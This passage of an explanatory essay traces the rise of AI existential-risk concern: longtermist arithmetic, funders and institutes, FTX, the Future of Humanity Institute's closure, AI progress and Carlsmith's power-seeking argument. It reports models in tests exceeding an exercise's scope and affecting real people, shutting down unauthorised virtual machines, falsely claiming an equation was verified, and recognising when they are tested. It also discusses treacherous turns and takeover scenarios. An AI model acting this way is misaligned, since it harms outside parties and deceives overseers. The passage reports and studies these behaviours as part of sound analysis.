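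Two books took these ideas to general readers. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. The largest share came from unaligned AI, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. Ord presented these figures as his own judgements. The AI figure is roughly the product of two guesses: a 50 per cent chance that machines more capable than people arrive this century, and a 20 per cent chance that their arrival leads to an existential catastrophe. Lowering the second guess to 2 per cent would reduce the figure to 1 in 100.

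MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) made the general case for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. He argued that future people matter, that there could be a huge number of them, and that people today can make their lives go better. The last claim is the hardest to establish, because the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Extinction is an exception because it is irreversible. MacAskill thought the permanent entrenchment of bad values might be another, for example if a regime used AGI to stay in power for as long as its machines kept running.

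MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves had also defended a stronger thesis, that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. Most of the problems with longtermism arise from this stronger thesis.

### One millionth of a percentage point

A calculation from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* shows how the stronger thesis works. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. Then the future contains

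10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives.

If someone reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives. A project certain to save a million people has only one hundredth of that expected gain, although the first project has a 99.999999 per cent chance of making no difference.

Bostrom called these assumptions conservative, since they leave out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including them raises the total to something like 10⁵² lives. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that this larger figure is right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is still worth 10³⁰ lives in expectation. By this reasoning, anyone with a faintly possible story about helping humanity survive has a stronger claim to funding than every hospital and famine appeal. Yudkowsky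 named the general problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with more happiness than the world has ever contained. You think he is lying, but he can keep raising the promise until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Each possible solution has a drawback. People could treat very small probabilities as zero, but then thousands of people who each make a negligible contribution to safety should all stop, even if their combined contribution is large. Or they could say that value has a ceiling, so that 10⁵² lives are not vastly better than 10¹⁶. This would block the mugger's argument, but it would also remove most of the astronomical value that made extinction seem so important. Greaves and MacAskill regard the problem of very small probabilities as one of the more plausible ways for their argument to fail.

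In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the numbers instead. The figure of 10¹⁶ lives depends on humanity surviving all the later centuries too. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, the chance of lasting even a hundred centuries is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. In a post for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, Thorstad uses a simple model to calculate the value of reducing this century's risk. Let *v* be the value of one century, *r* the risk of extinction in each century, and *f* the fraction of this century's risk that people remove. If every century is equally good, removing that fraction is worth *fv*. If each century is better than the last by *v*, it is worth *fv*/*r*. In the second case, with *r* at 20 per cent, removing all of this century's risk is worth five times the value of the present century, which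 is a great deal but far less than 10¹⁶ lives.

Oddly, people who think the world is very dangerous should therefore value this century's safety less than optimists do, because humanity will probably perish later anyway. Ord's title, *The Precipice*, suggests the usual reply, that humanity is on a dangerous stretch of path with safer ground beyond it. If the risk falls to 0.01 per cent a century after this century, humanity can expect about 10,000 more centuries. Cutting today's risk by one percentage point is then worth about 100 of them, even if later centuries are no better than this one. The astronomical value of cutting risk now therefore depends on a forecast that the danger will pass. Some longtermists expect aligned superintelligence to end the danger by protecting people from everything else, but that is a further claim about AI and needs its own evidence.

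One can take a risk of several per cent seriously without settling any of this. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, without counting future people. At half a per cent, it is 40 million. If $10 billion spent on safety research lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million people in expectation, at $1,250 each, which compares well with most government spending. Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman have argued along these lines that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes.

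This reply also has gaps. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so only part of it is a risk of death. A large risk is also no reason to fund a project unless the project reduces it, and nobody has measured how much $10 billion of research would reduce this one. Longtermists face the same problem, but the huge stakes in their argument make it easier to overlook.

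### Who paid for the institutes

Longtermism mattered more as a motive. It gave philosophers a reason to work on extinction decades before most AI researchers thought advanced AI was close, and some donors a reason to fund them.

In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a small part of it paid for Bostrom to hire a few people for three years. The resulting Future of Humanity Institute lasted until 2024.

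*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the institute's final report, records that up to 2016 it received about £2.5 million from Martin's school at Oxford, just under £1 million from private donors and £0.9 million from the reinsurance company Amlin. That is about £4.4 million over a decade, and some of the money was tied to other work. The European Union paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement, and Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

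The large grants came after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so they cannot explain why he wrote it. Researchers at the institute received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was three times what the Martin school, Amlin and private donors had provided in the first decade. The staff grew to about 40, and the big donations explain why someone who read the book in 2018 could find a job in the subject. Two people who had spent time at the institute, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, helped to develop the training method behind ChatGPT.

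Other bodies had appeared by then:

- Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012.
- The Future of Life Institute used most of the first $7 million it awarded, to 37 research teams in 2015, from Musk's $10 million. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ether, gave it tokens worth more than $600 million on paper.
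- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016, with Cambridge in the lead and Oxford as a partner. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in every subject, provided £10 million.
- The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 under Greaves. It combined philosophy with economics and aimed at conventional academic papers. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, for example, asks whether extinction is the right way to define the term and considers a name for events as good as such catastrophes are bad.

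Some of the funding came from the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council, which had no special attachment to longtermism, rather than from a handful of sympathetic billionaires. But a research council usually funds a project for only a few years, whereas Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's institute generous, unrestricted grants that let researchers follow the subject wherever they thought it led.

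Institutes could still employ only dozens of people. Effective altruists reached many more through 80,000 Hours, a careers service that MacAskill helped to found in 2011. Its article *The case for reducing existential risks* says that "our first priority should be to survive", which gives students who agree a reason to look for work on these risks.

### The 2023 philosophy fellowship

The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, recruited philosophers directly. It explains on its *About Us* page that the field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined", and that clarifying concepts is what philosophers do. The guest speakers at its 2023 fellowship included Greaves, Shelly Kagan and L. A. Paul of Yale, Lara Buchak of Princeton, and Peter Railton of Michigan. Most of them had become known for work in other areas of philosophy.

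The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists eighteen original papers by the fellows, on topics such as whether an AI system would let people shut it down. Some went to general journals, including *Inquiry* and the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. Fellows also received $50,000 for a workshop that brought philosophers together with technical researchers. For comparison, Jehn and colleagues found just under 40 documents on AI risk from 2023. Their search terms would have missed some of the eighteen, and several were still drafts, but one fellowship could clearly make a visible difference to such a small literature.

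The fellowship also led to a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, one of the main journals of analytic philosophy, with submissions due by 1 November 2023. This meets the test of publication in a general journal, but imperfectly, because both guest editors were already familiar with the subject. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini was one of the fellows, and Dan Hendrycks was the center's founder.

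The fellows did not simply repeat their sponsor's views. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) later argued in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, which would include work on biased hiring software. They thought it a mistake to reserve the name for work on catastrophes caused by future systems, as many safety organisations do in practice. Former fellows have also shaped the subject elsewhere. Simon Goldstein, for instance, co-wrote the paper on surviving advanced AI that began the long exchange in the first volume of *Philosophy of AI*.

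### What FTX cost

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a dedicated effective altruist, launched the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker. By September it had committed about $160 million. That summer, Ough writes, half the effective altruists in Oxford seemed to be travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

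Many recipients never got the money the fund had promised them, and others had to give money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million. FTX's administrators also sought records of $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Bankman-Fried's largest bet on AI had been an investment of $500 million in Anthropic, and the administrators sold that stake for more than twice as much to repay customers. The damage to reputations is harder to measure. One of the largest frauds in history had grown out of a philosophy of earning as much as possible in order to give it away, and MacAskill had personally encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money for that purpose.

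The collapse also provides an imperfect test of the theory that donors drove the rise in attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, when the field had just lost its biggest new source of money. Yet within six months Hinton had left Google and hundreds of scientists had signed the statement on extinction. Grants from the Future Fund cannot have sustained that interest, but earlier grants had already paid for the organisations that drafted the letters and for the experts whom journalists called.

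### Why Oxford closed the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, reported in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In 2020 the faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, with occasional exceptions, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Much of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million for the institute was never spent.

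Former staff blame university bureaucracy. One of them invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty judged researchers by papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that might change the world and had come to employ far more non-philosophers than philosophers. But some former staff also blame the institute. Sandberg admits that it neglected university politics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 in a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

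Two scandals made the institute's last years worse. The FTX scandal damaged the reputation of everyone connected with effective altruism, and in January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Neither scandal can have started the decline, because the hiring freeze came two years before either. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

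Most of this account comes from people who worked at the institute or sympathised with it. The head of the faculty declined to comment to Ough, and the university issued only a short statement thanking the institute for its contribution. When Ough's book went to press in mid-2025, the Global Priorities Institute, which employed MacAskill and took longtermism as seriously as Bostrom did, was still open in the same faculty. This counts against the idea that Oxford's philosophers shut down Bostrom's institute because they rejected longtermism.

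No single body has taken the institute's place. Its largest team, which worked on AI policy, had already left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Ord and MacAskill joined Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no tie to the university. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center in Stockholm. Dozens of the institute's other former researchers now work for AI companies, think tanks and governments. Within four months of the closure, the Faculty of Philosophy announced a Human-Centered AI Lab with entirely new staff, a promise of "big-picture thinking" and much more respect for classical philosophy. So the specialists on catastrophe have mostly moved to organisations outside universities, while philosophy departments advertise for people who work on AI in general. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving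 in November 2025.

### Ahmed's study of AI safety

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks this network of donors, institutes and advisers explains a lot about how the idea spread. According to a UC Santa Cruz notice (2025), one of her talks addresses how AGI went from a "niche thought experiment" to something that policymakers treat as inevitable. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

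Ahmed's team began its research in 2022, while she was at Princeton. She said in the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the team started by looking at the people and projects the Future Fund had paid for. They then examined four activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The Future Fund, for example, had offered up to $1.5 million for essays that substantially changed its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

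Ahmed and colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another. In their illustration, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, discusses it on a forum, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forum. Such people end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, so officials hear the community's ideas from several sources at once. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes a recent example of such a campus group, a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania whose members want to rescue humanity from AI.

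Ahmed said that much of the research appears on forums without peer review, and that people build on each other's posts very quickly because they think the matter is urgent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths in escaping its baggage. Ahmed was more critical of the money. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast discussion with Hendrix (2024), she described computer science professors who had used Future Fund grants to free themselves from teaching without asking what the fund was for. She also said that forum members sometimes advised each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Her fellow guest Jacob Metcalf said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Another guest, Émile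 Torres, went further and attacked the ideologies behind the field.

The study shows how one community recruits and sustains itself, but not how much of the public's concern comes from it. A team that starts with the recipients of one donor's grants will find people connected by money, but it would not find Hinton, who was at Google. Ahmed noticed that the community had continued without its patron. She had asked her co-authors why the research would matter if the community dissolved within a year, but by 2024 it had grown.

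Even a complete account of the funding would not show that the arguments are wrong. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of its origin the genetic fallacy. If a tobacco company pays for a study that finds cigarettes harmless, readers have good reason to check the study, but the evidence that it is false comes from other data on smokers' lungs. The donors behind AI safety have also paid for disagreement. Thorstad developed his criticisms while working at the Global Priorities Institute, and Carla Cremer, a former scholar at Bostrom's institute, told Ough that a good part of its research was of low quality.

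The funding matters more to readers who cannot check the arguments themselves and rely on how many experts agree. If donors mostly hire people who already think the risk is large, the number of worried experts will grow even without any new reason for worry. Donors also influence which questions researchers study in detail, so researchers may carefully answer weak objections while nobody writes up the strong ones.

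In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. In all three areas they found donors who rank and measure causes and try to change who counts as an expert. How much this matters depends on what other evidence is available. Doctors can check that deworming pills work by giving them to some patients and not others and comparing the results. For most of the time that Bostrom's institute existed, people who studied the dangers of superintelligence had no comparable way to test their claims.

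## How progress in AI changed the evidence

Researchers could begin to test claims about dangerous AI once companies had built systems general enough to experiment on. In 2014 Bostrom had to reason from premises about goals and intelligence, because the machine he worried about did not exist. By 2026 an evaluator could give a model a task, set limits and see whether the model kept to them. Some of Bostrom's premises now look stronger than they did in 2014, and others weaker.

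### From image recognition to open problems in mathematics

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Neural networks were decades old, and many researchers had decided that they did not work. The win gave people less reason to doubt that a machine could learn skills that nobody knows how to write down, such as recognising a cat. Much larger networks followed. According to figures that Burden and colleagues reproduce, the computing power behind leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, every 5.7 months from then until about 2015, and every 9.9 months after that. Over five years, computing power grows almost sixfold at the first rate and nearly 1,500-fold at the second.

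In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so strong players rely on judgement, and many people doubted that a machine could learn it. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that at the current rate of improvement a program might beat the world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo's win came two years after the book. AlphaGo could only play Go, however, so a sceptic could still say that general AI was a long way off.

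OpenAI's GPT-3 weakened that doubt in 2020. It was trained only to predict the next word in a huge body of text, yet it could add numbers, summarise articles, and write essays and poems. Researchers had also found that performance improves predictably as models, training data and computing power grow together. If all three grow by a factor of *x*, performance improves by a factor of *x*ᵃ, where *a* is a constant between 0 and 1. With an *a* of 0.1, a thousandfold increase only doubles performance. But Burden and colleagues note that some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, so companies could expect to build better models by spending more money, without waiting for new ideas.

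In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model related to GPT-3 and trained to follow instructions, on a free website. It was a smaller technical step than GPT-3, but it did more to weaken the belief that general AI was science fiction, because anyone could now try it.

People could still doubt that a language model would ever discover anything new. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls giving such a solution a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027, although he was more optimistic about AI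 than most forecasters. By November Anthropic was selling the general public a model that had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. The same model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Bostrom's expectations and the systems companies built

In many of Bostrom's examples, programmers write a goal into a machine, which then pursues it literally. Engineers train a language model on text and then on ratings of its answers, rather than writing a goal into it, and they hope that the behavior it learns will carry over to new situations. Current chatbots can explain why putting electrodes in a sponsor's brain, as a machine does in one of these examples, is a bad way to make the sponsor happy.

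This counts against the crudest version of the worry, in which a machine clever enough to take over the world is too literal-minded to understand what people want. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, had already argued that working out what an operator means is part of being intelligent, so engineers are unlikely to build a highly capable system that is very bad at it. But Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might understand that its programmers had meant something else and still not change course, because its goal was the one they had specified, so his argument did not depend on the machine's ignorance.

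The difficulty has therefore moved from stating a goal to finding out what goals training has produced. Burden and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. Outer misalignment occurs when engineers reward the wrong thing, such as answers people like when the engineers wanted true answers. Inner misalignment occurs when engineers reward the right thing but the system still develops some other aim, and behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves that aim.

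Development has also been slower and more public than a takeoff lasting days. Six years separate GPT-3 from the models of late 2026, several companies have stayed close together in capability, and outsiders have found faults in each version before the next one appeared. This weakens the premise that a single project would pull far ahead before anyone could react. Paul Christiano predicted something similar in 2018, reasoning that a technology usually has slightly worse predecessors, especially when many people are trying to build it. Public access is still incomplete, since Anthropic offers Mythos, the version of its best model with fewer restrictions, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

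Gradual progress in AI can also end badly. Burden and colleagues describe one of Christiano's scenarios, in which people hand law enforcement, companies and factories over to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes. The systems get better at reducing reports than at reducing crime, and their influence grows until people can no longer take it back, though no one could say exactly when that happened. If such a scenario is plausible, the argument for existential risk need not depend on a fast takeoff.

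The evidence that advanced AI would pursue goals, as Bostrom assumed, is stronger than it was when GPT-3 came out. In 2019 Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's institute, argued that advanced AI would consist of many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources. Early language models fitted neither his picture nor Bostrom's, since they were general but did nothing until somebody typed a prompt. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that companies would build agents because a system that acts is worth more to them than one that only gives advice. By 2026 companies were selling models that carry out long software projects with little supervision.

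### Unintended behaviour in tests

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most possible agents, and Garfinkel objected that engineers do not choose a design at random. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but passengers don't expect this in flight because designers select against it. The strength of the objection for AI depends on whether training selects against dangerous behaviour as reliably. Bostrom had no evidence on this in 2014, but developers now publish some.

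In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in ordinary tasks. If the model took those actions in order to complete the exercise, they are a mild case of instrumental convergence, because nobody had asked for them and they were useful only as a means.

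By then, Anthropic had already raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to low. It made the change in its *System Card* (2026) for the next version of the model, dated 1 September, and attributed it to greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

Developers have also reported deception. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal work, GPT-5.6 had permission to delete three virtual machines but could not find them, so it shut down work on three others without asking. It also edited a research draft to say, falsely, that an equation had been computed and verified. A careless employee might do either to finish a job, and neither requires a long-term plan.

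Bostrom's treacherous turn requires more than this, because the system has to recognise when people are testing it and hide an aim from them. There is now evidence of models recognising tests. OpenAI monitors its models for reasoning about how they will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on whether the model knows it is being tested. A model can recognise a test without hiding anything, but its good results are then weaker evidence that it is safe, as Bostrom said they would be.

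Better training does not necessarily reduce the total risk either. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying that the model was the "best-aligned model" it had released and probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much damage each time, the expected damage is two and a half times as high.

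### How "long-term" came to mean a few years

When Bostrom wrote in 2014 that superintelligence was somewhat likely this century, "long-term" was a fair description of the subject. Burden and colleagues report that a later forecasting method gave a 50 per cent chance of AI that transforms society by 2055. The method estimated when companies could afford to train a model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis said that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

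Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters and shows that in 2023 and 2024 they mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 mostly later. Every tracked forecaster who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has forecast some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. It became known for *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. They thought that year the most likely, although their median estimates were later. In November 2026 the group brought its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher"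 in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

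This is the first serious attempt to measure the feedback that Good described in 1965, but outsiders cannot check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. If AI's share were still 80 per cent, its contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.4. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, so at the bottom of METR's range little would have changed since the spring.

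Their forecast rests only partly on feedback. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending staff members' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Both methods depend on the trend continuing until AI can replace people. In September Anthropic still judged its best model well below its human researchers and engineers. That is compatible with METR's finding, because a tool can speed up researchers without being as good as they are.

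Other forecasters expect to wait decades. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the institute's spring survey. The table compares them with the AI Futures Project's forecast for its most similar milestone.

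| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Milestone | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
| Forecast | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 | Median expert: 80 per cent before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050 |

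Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. The experts gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, again assuming that it arrives this century, so their overall chance is roughly 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent. The AI Futures Project gives a higher chance of AGI by a date more than a decade earlier.

The different definitions do not explain much of this gap, because the AI Futures Project's milestone requires greater ability. The panel's version must be commercially available and affordable, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. Those conditions could add some years, but probably not two decades.

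The survey also closed six months before METR's assessment, and its short-range forecasts were soon out of date. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent success, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

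Todd compared a range of such forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders had mostly overestimated progress, but only slightly. The underestimates are a reason to expect earlier dates than the panel's. But Todd also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment so far, and the panel's milestone is about doing people's jobs, not passing tests.

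People also disagree about what happens after AI automates AI research. Some expect an economic transformation and others are sceptical, so METR (2025) ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would accelerate. Automated researchers might still have to wait for chips, experiments and factories. Bostrom would have called this a disagreement about recalcitrance. Better tests may not settle it soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

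The subject has changed whether or not advanced AI arrives in 2027. If it could arrive within ten or twenty years, most of the people at risk are already alive.

### Did progress cause the attention?

The timing of the largest rise in attention fits this explanation. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google, the statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit all came within a year of ChatGPT's release. Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds because of what the new systems could do.

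Progress in AI explains the earlier rise in interest less well. *Superintelligence*, Hawking's warnings, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million donation all came in 2014 and early 2015, before AlphaGo's victory and more than five years before GPT-3. Deep learning may have played a part, because specialists could see how quickly it was improving, and Bostrom had discussed his book with the founders of DeepMind. But image-recognition networks gave most people no reason to think about extinction. The book and its famous readers probably mattered more at that stage.

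The response to GPT-3 is also hard to explain on this theory. GPT-3 was a bigger technical advance than ChatGPT, yet no comparable open letter or summit followed it. ChatGPT mainly made the technology easier to use and free to try, so public attention seems to depend at least as much on what people can see for themselves as on what the systems can do. Progress doesn't fully explain government attention either, since official interest in catastrophic risk fell between the Bletchley summit in 2023 and the Paris summit in 2025 while models kept improving.

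## How philosophers have tested the argument

By 2024 philosophers had written enough about catastrophic risk from AI to warrant a survey. Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote one for *Philosophy Compass*, a journal that introduces readers to current debates. They divided the case for catastrophic risk into two arguments. The first is that AI systems would seek power because power would help them achieve their goals. The second is that human-level AI would lead to Good's intelligence explosion, which would make any power-seeking more dangerous.

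PhilArchive, a free online archive of philosophy papers, listed 300 items on AI safety in April 2025. The list is broad enough to include work on medical software and chatbots that imitate the dead, but it also includes papers on AI takeover and shutdown that *Philosophical Quarterly* and *Philosophical Studies* had accepted. Both are general journals, so these papers are stronger evidence than one special issue that philosophy journals would publish work on the subject.

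### Carlsmith's six premises

Many critics work from a version of the power-seeking argument by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. His argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Unlike Bostrom's argument, Carlsmith's does not assume a sudden takeoff, a single dominant project or a machine that maximises utility.

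Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The last column multiplies them together.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
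| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises. The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021, because companies already sell capable agents and compete to build better ones. Raising each of those two to 95 per cent and keeping his other figures gives about 9 per cent. Most of the remaining disagreement is about premises 3 to 5.

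Multiplying many probabilities can make a risk look smaller than it is, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the combined probability, whatever the argument is about. Six premises at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent. If each premise is split in two and every part is given 80 per cent, the result falls to 7 per cent.

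People also find it hard to judge a late premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. To estimate the probability of premise 5, Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Anyone who imagines today's world instead will probably estimate too low. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if somebody built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

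As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and multiplied their probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which gives slightly under 5 per cent. He did not think this proved much, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. When he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also warned that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

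The total is therefore a weak guide to the size of the risk. The list of premises is more useful, because critics can say which premise they think is wrong and others can look for evidence about it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, organises its evidence around claims close to Carlsmith's.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

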